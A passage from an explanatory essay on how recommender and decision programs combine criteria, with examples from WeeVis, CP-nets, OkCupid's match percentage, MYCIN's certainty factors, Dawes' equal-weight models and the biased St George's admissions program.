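| **C** | 100 + 0 + 75 = 175 | 100 + 0 + 75 = 175 |
| **D** | | 0 + 20 + 75 = 95 |

Without D, A and C tie for first place and B is last. Adding D moves B to first, even though D scores far below the top, because B no longer has the worst price on the list. A designer can prevent this by setting the ends of each scale in advance, regardless of which options are listed.

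### Cut-offs, and what to do when nothing passes

Cut-offs protect the nurse and are easy to explain and check, but they exclude near misses along with hopeless cases. A minimum of 5 for location excludes flat C, which scores 4, just as it would exclude a flat that scored 0. A flat-hunter who sets a limit of 1,000 euros will not see a flat at 1,005, even if it is better than all the others in every other way. Many people probably pick 1,000 because it is a round number and would happily pay five euros more, but they cannot reconsider a flat they never see.

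Strict requirements can also rule out every option, as the software buyer found. If the flat-hunter raises the minimum for price to 8 and keeps 5 for location and quiet, A fails on quiet, B on price and C on location. Each flat fails only one requirement, so choosing which requirement to drop determines the flat. Dropping the one for quiet, for example, leaves only A.

Constraint-based recommenders, which look for options that satisfy a list of requirements, handle this formally. Uta and colleagues define a minimal conflict as a set of requirements that no single option can meet in full, but where dropping any one requirement lets some option meet the rest. A minimal diagnosis is a set of requirements whose removal leaves at least one option, with none removed unnecessarily. The flat-hunter has one conflict, made up of all three requirements, and three possible diagnoses.

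The program then needs a way to choose between diagnoses. *An Overview of Direct Diagnosis and Repair Techniques* (Felfernig, Reiterer and colleagues, 2021) describes how WeeVis, a wiki-based tool for building recommenders, does this. In the paper's example, a customer wants a computer for scientific work, and later asks for a particular motherboard and a particular processor. Under the catalogue's rules, neither part is suitable for scientific work, so the customer can give up either the scientific work or both parts. WeeVis assumes that people enter their most important requirements first, so it proposes changing the motherboard and the processor, even though this changes two answers instead of one. It never proposes changing the customer's country, because the designers gave that question a "keep" tag. The paper suggests the same tag for age and gender, which are facts about the customer,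 not wishes.

The algorithm behind this, FastDiag, sorts the requirements by importance and splits the list in half. If dropping the less important half leaves at least one product, all the requirements in the more important half can stay. The algorithm keeps splitting until it finds the requirements that must be dropped. This is fast enough to use while a customer waits.

The weak point is the assumption about order. If the form had asked about parts before purpose, the same answers would have led WeeVis to drop the scientific-work requirement and recommend an unsuitable computer. Other methods need a similar assumption. QuickXplain, a well-known algorithm for finding conflicts, relies on a linear order of preference among the requirements (*An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets*, 2021). Designers who use cut-offs also have to rank the attributes when no item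 passes all of them.

Letting the customer decide is safer. WeeVis works out up to three diagnoses and shows the products that each would allow. Uta and colleagues describe interfaces that group products by the compromise they require, for example with a message that some products meet most of the requirements but need a paid licence. A flat-hunter could see A under "if you can put up with noise" and B under "if you can pay more". This works well for three requirements, but with a dozen there may be too many possible compromises to show.

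### Strict priority and the hotel recommender

Under a strict order of priority, the program compares options on the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break a tie. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries arrange words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. With price first, C beats A by 10 to 9, even though A's location is much better. If a small rent increase lowers C's price score to 9, the two flats tie on price and A wins on location by 9 to 4.

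The more precisely the program measures the first attribute, the less the others matter. Two flats rarely have exactly the same rent in euros, so a flat that is one euro cheaper ranks higher however noisy it is, which is probably not what someone means by "price comes first".

A designer might try to fix this by telling the program to ignore differences in rent of less than 50 euros. Suppose flat X costs 1,000 euros and scores 2 for quiet, Y costs 1,040 and scores 5, and Z costs 1,080 and scores 8. Y beats X because the rents are close and Y is quieter, and Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because it is 80 euros cheaper. The preferences form a cycle, so there is no best flat to recommend. Fixed price bands would avoid the cycle, but a difference of one euro would again decide the ranking at the boundary between two bands.

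When every attribute is a yes or no, a weighted sum can reproduce a strict order of priority. Each weight only has to be larger than all the lower ones put together. With weights of 4 for a pool, 2 for Wi-Fi and 1 for a restaurant, a hotel with only a pool gets 4 and beats a hotel with only the other two, which gets 3.

Halimeh and colleagues' hotel recommender also starts from a ranked list of facilities, but its weights fall too slowly to enforce a strict order. The weights also stop falling at 0.2, so a guest's fifth and sixth choices count equally even though the guest ranked one above the other.

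The program then discards every hotel with a score below 1. This removes some hotels that match a ranked facility, although Halimeh and colleagues describe the discarded hotels as matching none. A hotel that has only the guest's second choice scores 0.8 and is discarded, while one that has only the first choice scores exactly 1.0 and is kept. A guest who was almost indifferent between the two facilities would be surprised that such a slight preference decided whether a hotel was kept.

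The program scores 97 hotels with an environmental certificate and 97 without one separately, and keeps the best 30 from each group. It then picks two from each group so that all four match the guest on the same set of top-ranked facilities, which can leave out higher-scoring hotels. If the best certified hotel has a pool and none of the leading uncertified hotels does, the guest may not see that hotel. This makes sense in an experiment on how explanations affect choices, because a difference in facilities would have confounded the results. A booking site that did the same would give customers a worse list than it could have made from their answers.

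### Preferences that depend on something else

A flat-hunter might say, "If it is far away, I want parking." None of the rules so far can express this directly, because the value of parking depends on another attribute. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) developed a method for such preferences, the conditional preference network (CP-net). For each attribute, the user states which other attributes their preference depends on and which value they prefer in each case, all else being equal.

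People often leave "all else being equal" unsaid. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant that it would be better than a square table that was otherwise much the same, not that any round table, however ugly or expensive, would be better than any square one.

Suppose the flat-hunter prefers near to far. If the flat is far away, they want a parking space. If it is near, they would rather not have one, because they would sell the car and could use the space as a garden. These statements are enough to rank all four combinations:

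1. near, without parking
2. near, with parking
3. far, with parking
4. far, without parking

The first combination beats the second because the flat-hunter doesn't want parking at a nearby flat. The second beats the third because it is nearer and otherwise the same. The third beats the fourth because the flat-hunter needs parking at a distant flat. The user did not have to supply any numbers. A weighted sum could not produce this ranking, since parking would need a negative weight near the centre and a positive one further out.

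Finding the best combination is also easy. The program settles each attribute after the ones it depends on. If there are no flats nearby, it sets the distance to "far", checks what the user wants in that case, and looks for parking. This works well for configuring a computer, because most parts can be combined freely. A flat-hunter, though, has to choose from the flats that exist, and the best combination may not be among them. The program then has to compare particular flats with each other, which can be much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) points out that this kind of comparison is NP-hard even when no attributes depend on each other in a circle, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the number of attributes grows.

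A bigger limitation of a short questionnaire is that the answers may not determine which of two options the user prefers. A user who says only that cheaper, more central and quieter flats are better, all else being equal, has given no reason to choose between A, B and C, because each beats each of the others on at least one attribute. The user has not said how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Boutilier and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for questions that people can answer easily.

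Conditions do settle some of these trade-offs, as they did for parking. In an example from the paper, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. They want fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish, and they want white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These preferences settle every comparison among the eight possible dinners except whether meat with the wrong soup and the wrong wine is better than fish with the right ones.

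Statements that sound reasonable can also contradict each other. Suppose another flat-hunter says that distance doesn't matter, but that they want parking if the flat is far away and no parking if it is near. If distance makes no difference when all else is equal, a near flat with parking is as good as a far flat with parking. The far flat with parking is better than a far flat without it, which is as good as a near flat without parking. So a near flat with parking must be better than a near flat without it, but the flat-hunter said the opposite. Boutilier and colleagues show that no ranking can satisfy preferences with this pattern.

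The flat-hunter is being rational. They probably don't mind the distance as long as the parking suits it, which is not a preference about distance with all else equal. One solution is to treat distance and parking as a single attribute with four values and ask the user to rank them.

### OkCupid's match percentage

A dating site has to score how well each person suits the other, and then combine the two scores. OkCupid's *Calculating Match Percentages* (2012) explains how the site did this. For each question, users gave their own answer, the answers they would accept from somebody else, and how important the question was to them. In *Inside OKCupid*, Rudder, one of the site's founders, explains that users' own answers were not enough, because two people who both love being the centre of attention may make a terrible couple. Operation Match's double questions had served the same purpose.

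OkCupid turned the importance ratings into points. An irrelevant question was worth 0, a slightly important one 1, a somewhat important one 10, a very important one 50 and a mandatory one 250. Each person's satisfaction with the other was the share of their points that the other earned by giving acceptable answers.

OkCupid's own example has two questions, one about how organised you are and one about whether you have ever cheated in a relationship. You are very organised and want a partner who is organised or average, which is very important to you. You have never cheated and want a partner who hasn't either, but this is only a little important to you. The other person, B, is averagely organised and has cheated. B wants someone who is also averagely organised, which is a little important, and who has never cheated, which is somewhat important.

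You have 50 + 1 = 51 points to give. B earns the 50 for tidiness and misses the 1 for cheating, so your satisfaction is 50/51, or about 98%. B has 1 + 10 = 11 points to give. You miss the 1 because you are too organised and earn the 10, so B's satisfaction is 10/11, or about 91%. OkCupid multiplied the two and took the square root, which is called the geometric mean:

√(50/51 × 10/11) ≈ 94%

An ordinary average would have given almost the same result here. The two methods differ more when one person is much more satisfied than the other. If both people are 50% satisfied, both methods give 50%. If one is 100% satisfied and the other 0%, the average is still 50% but the geometric mean is 0. Rudder prefers the geometric mean because, he argues, affection has to be mutual. Multiplying the flats' scores rewarded balance in the same way, which is why flat B came first.

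OkCupid's documentation also gives a less convincing reason, which treats each satisfaction score as the probability that the two people would get along and multiplies the scores as if they were independent. But the scores are shares of importance points, not probabilities. Even if they were probabilities, 98% times 91% is 89%, and taking the square root raises this to 94%, which is no longer the probability of both. In 2014, OkCupid ran an experiment on the separate question of whether people with high percentages liked each other more.

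The point values matter more than the choice of average. Five very important questions equal one mandatory question, so the scale is much closer to a strict order of priority than the hotel recommender's. OkCupid would not let users change the values, arguing that somebody might enter "something ridiculous like (0, 1, 2, 3, 4)", which would have made a mandatory question worth only four slightly important ones.

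Even so, a wrong answer to a "mandatory" question only lowered a person's score and did not exclude them. Somebody who gave the wrong answer to one mandatory question and the right answer to 20 very important ones would earn 1,000 of 1,250 points, or 80%. OkCupid explained that many users chose "mandatory" too freely and would have been upset if it had removed people from their results. This was a sensible way to handle near misses, but a user who truly could not accept a smoker had no way to rule smokers out through the questions, and the loss of 250 points might not lower a smoker's ranking enough.

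The last step corrected for how little the site knew about some couples. Two people who had answered one question in common could be a perfect match by luck, so OkCupid subtracted 1 divided by the number of questions they shared. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the two satisfaction scores and n for the number of shared questions, the published percentage was:

match = √(s₁ × s₂) − 1/n

You and B share two questions, so the site would subtract 50 points and show about 44%. A couple needed 100 shared questions to reach 99%.

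The subtraction is better understood as a rule of thumb for ranking people the site knew little about than as a margin of error, which is what OkCupid called it. OkCupid overstated its precision by saying that it published the lowest percentage a match could statistically be. For a couple with 50 shared questions and a score of 84%, the formula gives a margin of 2 points, but a pollster who found that 84% of 50 randomly chosen people agreed with something would report a margin of about 10 points. As a ranking rule, it put a couple who agreed on everything but shared only two questions below a couple who scored 60% on 100 shared questions, because the first score fell to 50% and the second only to 59%. It also gave users a good reason to answer more questions.

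## Where the weights come from

Flat A scores highest when price, location and quiet have equal weight, but tripling the weight on quiet gives B 30 points, C 29 and A 24.

OkCupid's staff and the designers of the hotel recommender chose the numerical weights themselves. A designer who wants the weights to come from people can ask them how important each attribute is, ask what they would give up for it, infer the weights from their choices between pairs of options, or fit the weights to decisions already on file. These methods can produce different weights for the same person.

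### Rating importance

The quickest method is to ask the user to rate each attribute from 0 to 10 and divide each rating by the total. Someone who gives price 3, location 3 and quiet 9 gets weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and flat B ranks first.

The question "how important is quiet?" has no definite answer. In a weighted sum, the weight on quiet measures how much it is worth to go from the bottom of the quiet scale to the top, compared with doing the same for price, so it depends on where each scale begins and ends. Suppose a flat-hunter would pay 10 euros a month for each decibel less of noise, and the rents on offer span 400 euros. If the noisiest flat is 40 decibels louder than the quietest, that difference is worth 400 euros, so quiet and price should have equal weights. If all the flats are on similar streets and differ by only 8 decibels, the difference is worth 80 euros, and quiet should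 have a fifth of the weight of price, even though the flat-hunter minds noise just as much as before.

People who answer the question have to imagine a range of noise, and the form doesn't record which one. Someone who pictures a flat above a nightclub will rate quiet very highly, and the program may apply that rating to a difference of 8 decibels. The hotel recommender didn't have this problem because a hotel either has a pool or doesn't.

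Decision analysts have a remedy called swing weighting. The user imagines a flat with the worst value on the list for every attribute, then chooses the attribute they would most like to improve to the best value on the list. That improvement gets 100 points, and the user rates the others against it. In the 8-decibel case, the flat-hunter should give price 100 and quiet 20.

Users also give up nothing by rating something as important, so they can call everything important. OkCupid's users did something like this when they marked too many questions as mandatory.

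### MYCIN's experts

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. The program depended on numbers that experts supplied in interviews. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, from the team's own history of the project, classes it as an expert system, a program meant to solve complex problems at an expert's level while remaining understandable and easy to extend. MYCIN's numbers measured the strength of evidence rather than the importance of an attribute, but as with preference weights, the team had to turn people's judgement into numbers.

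*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that the experts used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to" rather than numbers. The program therefore prompted them for a number with each new rule. In an example from *Knowledge Engineering*, an expert enters the rule that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, stains gram-negative, grows without oxygen, came from the patient's blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The program prompts the expert to rate the certainty of this conclusion on a scale of 1 to 10. The expert types 9, and the program stores 0.9.

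A knowledge engineer, who translated between the expert and the program, added each new rule and reran old cases to check whether it had spoiled any of them. The engineer and the expert discussed any errors, and then the expert tried new cases until something else failed. MYCIN had about 200 rules by the mid-1970s and eventually about 500.

Some experts found it hard to choose a number without seeing similar rules. They could tell that the evidence in a new rule was stronger than in one existing rule and weaker than in another, and they chose a number between those two. The finished numbers clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, so the experts may mostly have been distinguishing strong evidence from weak.

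The meaning of the numbers in MYCIN's rules was also unclear. Most combined the probability of a diagnosis with the harm of missing it. For example, the rules gave extra weight to the bacterium Pseudomonas in burned patients, partly because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A low number could also mean that the expert doubted the rule itself. Even a doctor who read every rule could not tell which of these a particular 0.2 reflected.

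Even a good number could produce a bad result when the program combined it with others. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a diagnosis separately and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the evidence in favour to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything below 0.2, so one such rule could cancel any number of supporting rules. In about 1977 the team changed the formula, and the same evidence gave 0.99. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the numbers was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them.

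The team kept the system of one number per rule because MYCIN made excellent decisions despite it, but the numbers took a lot of work to obtain. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that the team underestimated both the intellectual effort of building a good set of rules and how much an expert had to know about the rest of the program to write them.

### Judging trade-offs

Asking people what they would give up avoids the vague word "important". Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the classic version of this approach, multi-attribute utility theory, in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

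An analyst might describe two imaginary flats in equally good locations. One scores 9 for price and 4 for quiet. The other scores 6 for quiet, and the analyst asks how low its price score would have to be for the flat-hunter to find the two equally good. If the answer is 3, six points of price are worth two points of quiet:

6 × w(price) = 2 × w(quiet)

Quiet therefore has three times the weight of price. If the answer to a similar question shows that a point of location is worth a point of price, the weights are 0.2 for price, 0.2 for location and 0.6 for quiet. Weighting three attributes takes two such questions, and weighting a dozen takes eleven. The range problem disappears because each question specifies the levels being compared.

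Keeney and Raiffa also used gambles. The flat-hunter chooses between a flat that is as quiet as possible but the worst in every other respect, and a gamble with probability p of a flat that is the best in every respect and probability 1 − p of one that is the worst in every respect. The weight on quiet is the value of p at which the two options seem equally good to them. The analyst repeats the question for each attribute and adds up the answers.

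If the answers add up to 1, a weighted sum suits this person. If they add up to less, the attributes are worth more together than separately, and the formula needs an extra term. For two attributes it is:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are a flat's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and k₁ and k₂ are the answers to the gambles. If both answers are 0.3, a flat that is perfect on one attribute and worst on the other gets 0.3. A flat halfway up both scales gets 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.4. With a weighted sum, the halfway flat could never score higher than both of the lopsided ones. The formula still assumes that a person's attitude to risk on one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other. But the gambles can show that a weighted sum is the wrong rule, which importance ratings can't do because they produce weights whether or not the rule fits.

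The method's weakness is that its questions are hard to answer. The flat-hunter has never faced a gamble on flats, and a slip in one answer can change the result. If the flat-hunter had said 6 instead of 3 in the first comparison, quiet would have had only one and a half times the weight of price, and C would have won with 21.5 points against 21 for each of the others. A careful analyst asks extra questions to catch contradictions and lets the person revise their answers. The extra time may be worthwhile for choosing an airport site, but probably not for choosing a hotel.

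### Comparing options in pairs

Saying which of two flats is better is usually easier than saying by how much, as MYCIN's experts found with their rules. Each choice also limits what the weights can be. Suppose price and location equally share the weight not given to quiet. A flat-hunter who chooses B over A must then give quiet more than 3/7 of the total weight (about 43%). If they also choose C over B, quiet must have less than half. The program can use this range of 43% to 50% to rank flats that the flat-hunter has never seen.

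Real choices are less tidy, and someone may pick B over A on Monday and A over B on Friday. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by treating choices as partly random. Each option has a score s, and the probability that someone chooses option i over option j depends on the difference:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

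If B's score is 2 and A's is 1, people should choose B about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, they should choose B half the time. A program fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. To get weights for attributes, it writes each score as a weighted sum of the attributes and fits the weights instead of the scores.

Chatbot developers use the same model to learn from people's choices between two answers. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, found that the model becomes fragile when some preferences are nearly certain. Their example uses abstract options. In an equivalent one with two decent flats, X and Y, and a damp basement, people choose X over the basement 99% of the time and Y over the basement 98% of the time. Nobody has compared X with Y, so the model has to predict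 that choice from those two percentages.

The model predicts how X will do against Y by dividing their odds. X beats the basement by 99 to 1 and Y beats it by 49 to 1, so X should beat Y by about 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. But if a small fitting error changes X's 99% to 98.01%, its odds fall to about 49 to 1, and the prediction for X against Y is 50%. If the error changes it to 99.99%, the odds rise to 9,999 to 1, and the prediction is 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for this case, but their formula gives 99.5%.) Depending on its direction, an error of about one percentage point makes X and Y look equally good or makes X look almost always better.

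This happens because the comparisons with the basement contain little information about X and Y. Nearly everyone prefers both to the basement, so the model has to rank X and Y by the choices of the few people who don't.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether this happens in a language model trained on such data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one version, 99% of the comparisons between dogs and birds favoured dogs, and they varied the share favouring birds over cats from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. No example compared dogs with cats. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preferences from near 0 to near 100%. The researchers think the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may explain why some of these jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them. Because of these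 mismatches, the experiment supports the general warning better than the exact formula.

The suggested remedies are to tone down the extreme preferences in the data or to have people rank three or more options at a time. Rankings make the model more stable but cost more to collect. A questionnaire designer could more simply ask about X and Y directly. Comparisons with an obviously bad option are easy to answer but mostly provide little useful information.

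### Copying past decisions

If somebody has already made many similar decisions, a program can look for the weights that best reproduce them, without anyone having to answer questions. For example, a university might have the grades and test scores of past applicants, along with the selectors' decisions. Regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that bring the formula's results closest to those decisions.

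A formula that copies how a person weighs evidence can predict better than that person. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, describes a study in which 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Formulas that copied how each of the 80 weighed the measures averaged 0.50, and every formula beat the person it copied. The usual explanation is that a formula weighs the measures the same way every time, while a person gets tired or distracted.

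A formula removes only the inconsistent mistakes. It repeats the consistent ones, as a London medical school discovered in the 1980s.

Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, helped read its applications and wanted to save time and treat applicants more consistently. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose whom to interview and wrote a program to imitate them. In 1979 the program and the selectors both graded the applicants, and their grades agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

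The selectors had been discriminating, so the program did too. The application form didn't ask about race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes how he discovered the discrimination. In November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school, he happened to pass an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When Evans changed the entry to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection.

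The 18-point gap matches what the Commission for Racial Equality found when it investigated. IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three on average. According to the editorial, up to 60 people a year, out of about 2,000 applicants, may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. The commission published its report in February 1988. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the school accepted the findings and changed its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

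Franglen's test could not have revealed the problem because it measured agreement with the selectors, and a program that ignored applicants' origins would have agreed with them less often. When he adjusted the program until it matched their decisions, he also made it match their prejudice. The school took the 90 to 95% agreement as evidence that the selectors' decisions were sound, when it showed only that the program reproduced them accurately.

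The commission could prove the bias because it was in a written rule. The editorial notes that St George's admitted a higher proportion of students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. Twelve per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, which had no such program. But a written rule helps only if somebody reads it and can act on what they find. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained. Evans knew, but when he raised the matter in 1984, his manager told him to keep it confidential.

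### Matching a person's attitude to risk

A program that copies decisions can also try to reproduce how one person chooses. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, tested this with three invented customers. Alex, who avoids risk, has a risk tolerance of 0, Brie has 0.5, and Chad has 1. Someone like Chad might accept a high deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurance does) in return for a lower monthly premium. Each question described a household and offered four options, and the system had to choose the one that suited the customer.

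The older kind of system learned from 5,000 example questions. For each option, it looked up similar past cases, estimated how much risk tolerance the option implied, and chose the option whose estimate was closest to the customer's number. The alternative, a language model (GPT-4 or GPT-5), received a written description of the customer and no examples. It answered each question five times as the right customer and five times as the other two, and the researchers subtracted the second set of votes from the first.

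The older system and GPT-4 each chose correctly on 89.2% of the test questions, 1,000 for each customer. GPT-5 scored 89.5%, a difference of about nine answers in 3,000. The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad but did worse for Brie, for whom the older system was more reliable. Mainali and colleagues suspect that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without borrowing words from the two extremes. A program that works with numbers can use 0.5, or 0.6 for someone slightly bolder. Newer language models may do better with Brie, but a description such as "fairly cautious" will still be less exact than a number.

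The study is weaker evidence about real customers, because nobody like Brie ever chose a plan. The researchers started with a dataset that labelled options by the type of person they suited, turned the labels into four numbers, and trained a neural network to estimate the risk tolerance behind every option. They took the "correct" answers from those estimates, so the 89% measures agreement with a constructed standard, much as Franglen's figure measured agreement with the selectors.

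### When equal weights are good enough

Dawes argued that getting the weights right, which is the aim of all these methods, often isn't worth it. For each of several data sets, he and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, making sure only that each attribute counted in the right direction. They also tried equal weights. This table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual outcomes. The fitted weights come from regression on one part of the data, and the researchers tested them on another part.

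| Prediction | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or neurosis** | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| **Grades, Illinois judges** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Grades, Oregon judges** | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Later ratings by teachers** | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the copies of the judges, or better. The judges' expertise therefore seems to have been in knowing which attributes mattered and in which direction, rather than how much. Equal weights beat the copies in every row and fitted weights in three of the four, although the two rows about grades cover the same 90 students and are not independent evidence.

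Fitted weights do worse than equal weights when there is too little data, because they pick up accidents of the sample. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 cases per attribute. The study of grades had nine per attribute. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score, and there the fitted weights were clearly better. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's later summary of Dawes, that equal weights are likely to be just as accurate on new cases as fitted ones. That is a fair rule for small samples, such as ten choices by a flat-hunter, but it overrates equal weights for large ones.

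A doctor in a bar once asked Dawes whether one of his crude formulas could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along. Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. In data on 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a later study, the formula correlated 0.40 with people's ratings of their own happiness, though neither rate was a significant predictor alone.

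Equal weights can also settle a dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents said the bullets caused far worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders, so the researchers had ballistics experts rate bullets on those three criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal. The formula picked a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three criteria, and the city council accepted it. No set of positive weights could have favoured the old bullet, so the policymakers hadn't needed to agree on weights to reject it.

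Equal weights work only if somebody chooses sensible attributes and knows which direction is better. They would not have prevented the discrimination at St George's as long as the formula included the applicant's origin. As in any weighted sum, the attributes also need comparable scales. Dawes compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades hardly count. Dawes says that serious applicants score between 500 and 800 on the test and have averages between 3 and 4. Rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1 gives the first applicant 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13 and the second 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, so the second ranks higher.

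Recommenders have the most trouble with the condition that good attributes should not be negatively correlated. Dawes compares a formula that counts X twice and Y once with one that counts Y twice and X once. If X and Y are unrelated, the two formulas have a correlation of 0.8, so they rank most options similarly. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, as quiet and a central location might, the correlation between the formulas falls to 0.5. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, it falls to zero, and one ranking doesn't help predict the other. Good attributes are often negatively correlated in a list of flats worth considering, because a flat that is cheap, central and quiet doesn't stay on the market for long.

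Dawes also mostly predicted outcomes that were the same whoever made the prediction, such as a student's grades, but how good a flat is depends on who will live in it. Equal weights recommend flat A to a student who is hardly ever at home, which may be fine, but they also recommend it to the nurse who has to sleep during the day.

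## Testing stated criteria against actual attraction

Weights and cut-offs are useful only if people like the options that satisfy them. Dating is a good place to test this, because psychologists can ask people what they want in a partner, introduce them to strangers, and then ask how much they liked each one.

### The Minnesota dance and Byrne's couples

In 1966 Elaine Walster and three other psychologists published the results of the computer dance at the University of Minnesota. The 376 men and 376 women expected a computer to match them with someone who shared their interests, but the researchers paired them at random, apart from the rule about height. Raters scored each student's looks, and the students reported how much they liked their partners.

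The raters' score for a woman's looks correlated at 0.44 with how much her partner liked her. For a man's looks, the correlation was 0.36. Squaring these correlations shows that looks accounted for about 19% of the variation in how much men liked their partners and 13% of the variation in how much women liked theirs. Test scores and personality measures did little to predict how much a student's partner liked them.

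The dance tested what makes someone likeable to a random partner, so it doesn't show whether matching on interests would have worked. It does offer a hint about cut-offs, though. Unlike Operation Match, the Minnesota pairing ignored religion. Some couples never went to the dance, and most of them gave a difference of religion as the reason, applying the cut-off themselves.

In a study published in 1970, Donn Byrne and two colleagues gave several hundred students a questionnaire about their attitudes and personality. They then paired up 44 couples, some of whom had agreed on most of the answers and some of whom had disagreed on most. Each couple spent half an hour together. Students liked their dates more if the two had given similar answers, and also if the date was good-looking.

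This is better evidence for the Univac approach of matching similar people than anything the television show produced. But Byrne compared couples from the two ends of the scale, which makes a difference easier to find. A questionnaire that separates these extremes may help much less in ranking ten candidates who are all fairly similar to the client. Byrne also chose the rule himself, and the students had not asked for someone who agreed with them.

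In *An extrapolation of the physical attractiveness and sex variables within the Byrne attraction paradigm*, Schoedel, Frederickson and Knight (1975) asked students why they had liked or disliked their dates. More of the men mentioned appearance and more of the women mentioned attitudes, but the researchers reported that these explanations did not fit the students' actual responses.

Schoedel and colleagues also found a reason to distrust people who say they like someone because they think alike. They showed 40 students a photograph of an attractive or unattractive stranger of the opposite sex and asked them to fill in a 15-item attitude survey as the stranger would. They measured assumed disagreement by adding up the gaps between these guesses and the student's own answers, on a scale from 0 to 75. The average was 19 for attractive strangers and 24 for unattractive ones. When 40 residents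 of an apartment complex in Oklahoma City chose the most or least attractive photograph themselves, the averages were 18 and 33. The participants knew nothing about the strangers' opinions, so they must have been guessing from looks. Byrne's result avoids this problem because he measured agreement from questionnaires that both people had filled in before they met.

### OkCupid's false match scores

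OkCupid's match percentage predicted whether users would exchange messages and contact details. But users could see the percentage, so they might have been talking to high matches simply because the site recommended them. To test this, OkCupid told pairs whose true match was 30% that it was 90% (Rudder, 2014, *We Experiment On Human Beings!*).

These users sent more first messages than they would have if shown the true figure. They were also more likely to exchange four messages, OkCupid's threshold for a real conversation. The site then told good matches that they were bad ones, and The Register (2014) reported that their odds of having a conversation dropped.

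Pairs were most likely to have a conversation when their true score was high and they were also shown a high score. When only one of the two scores was high, it made little difference which. Rudder concludes that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", but that the algorithm also works.

The evidence for the algorithm is weaker than the evidence for suggestion, because OkCupid could choose the score a couple saw but not how well they really matched. Under its formula, a couple could get a low score because they disagreed or because they had answered few of the same questions. People who answer hundreds of questions may also be more eager to talk to their matches, so couples with a true 90% score might have talked more even if their answers didn't predict compatibility. Rudder also gave no sample size.

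Four messages are also a poor measure of attraction. A user named Jennifer commented under the post that she had sat through two-hour dates with matches above 90% who bored her, hoping things would improve because the number was so high. If many users did the same, the false scores made people more patient with each other without making them like each other more. Either way, a service that displays its scores can't treat its users' behaviour as independent proof that the scores are right.

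### Rater, partner and pair

Suppose Ana goes speed-dating and gives Ben 7 out of 9 for how much she wants to see him again. This could mean that the two are unusually well suited, that Ana likes nearly everyone, or that nearly everyone likes Ben. The other ratings from the event can distinguish between these explanations.

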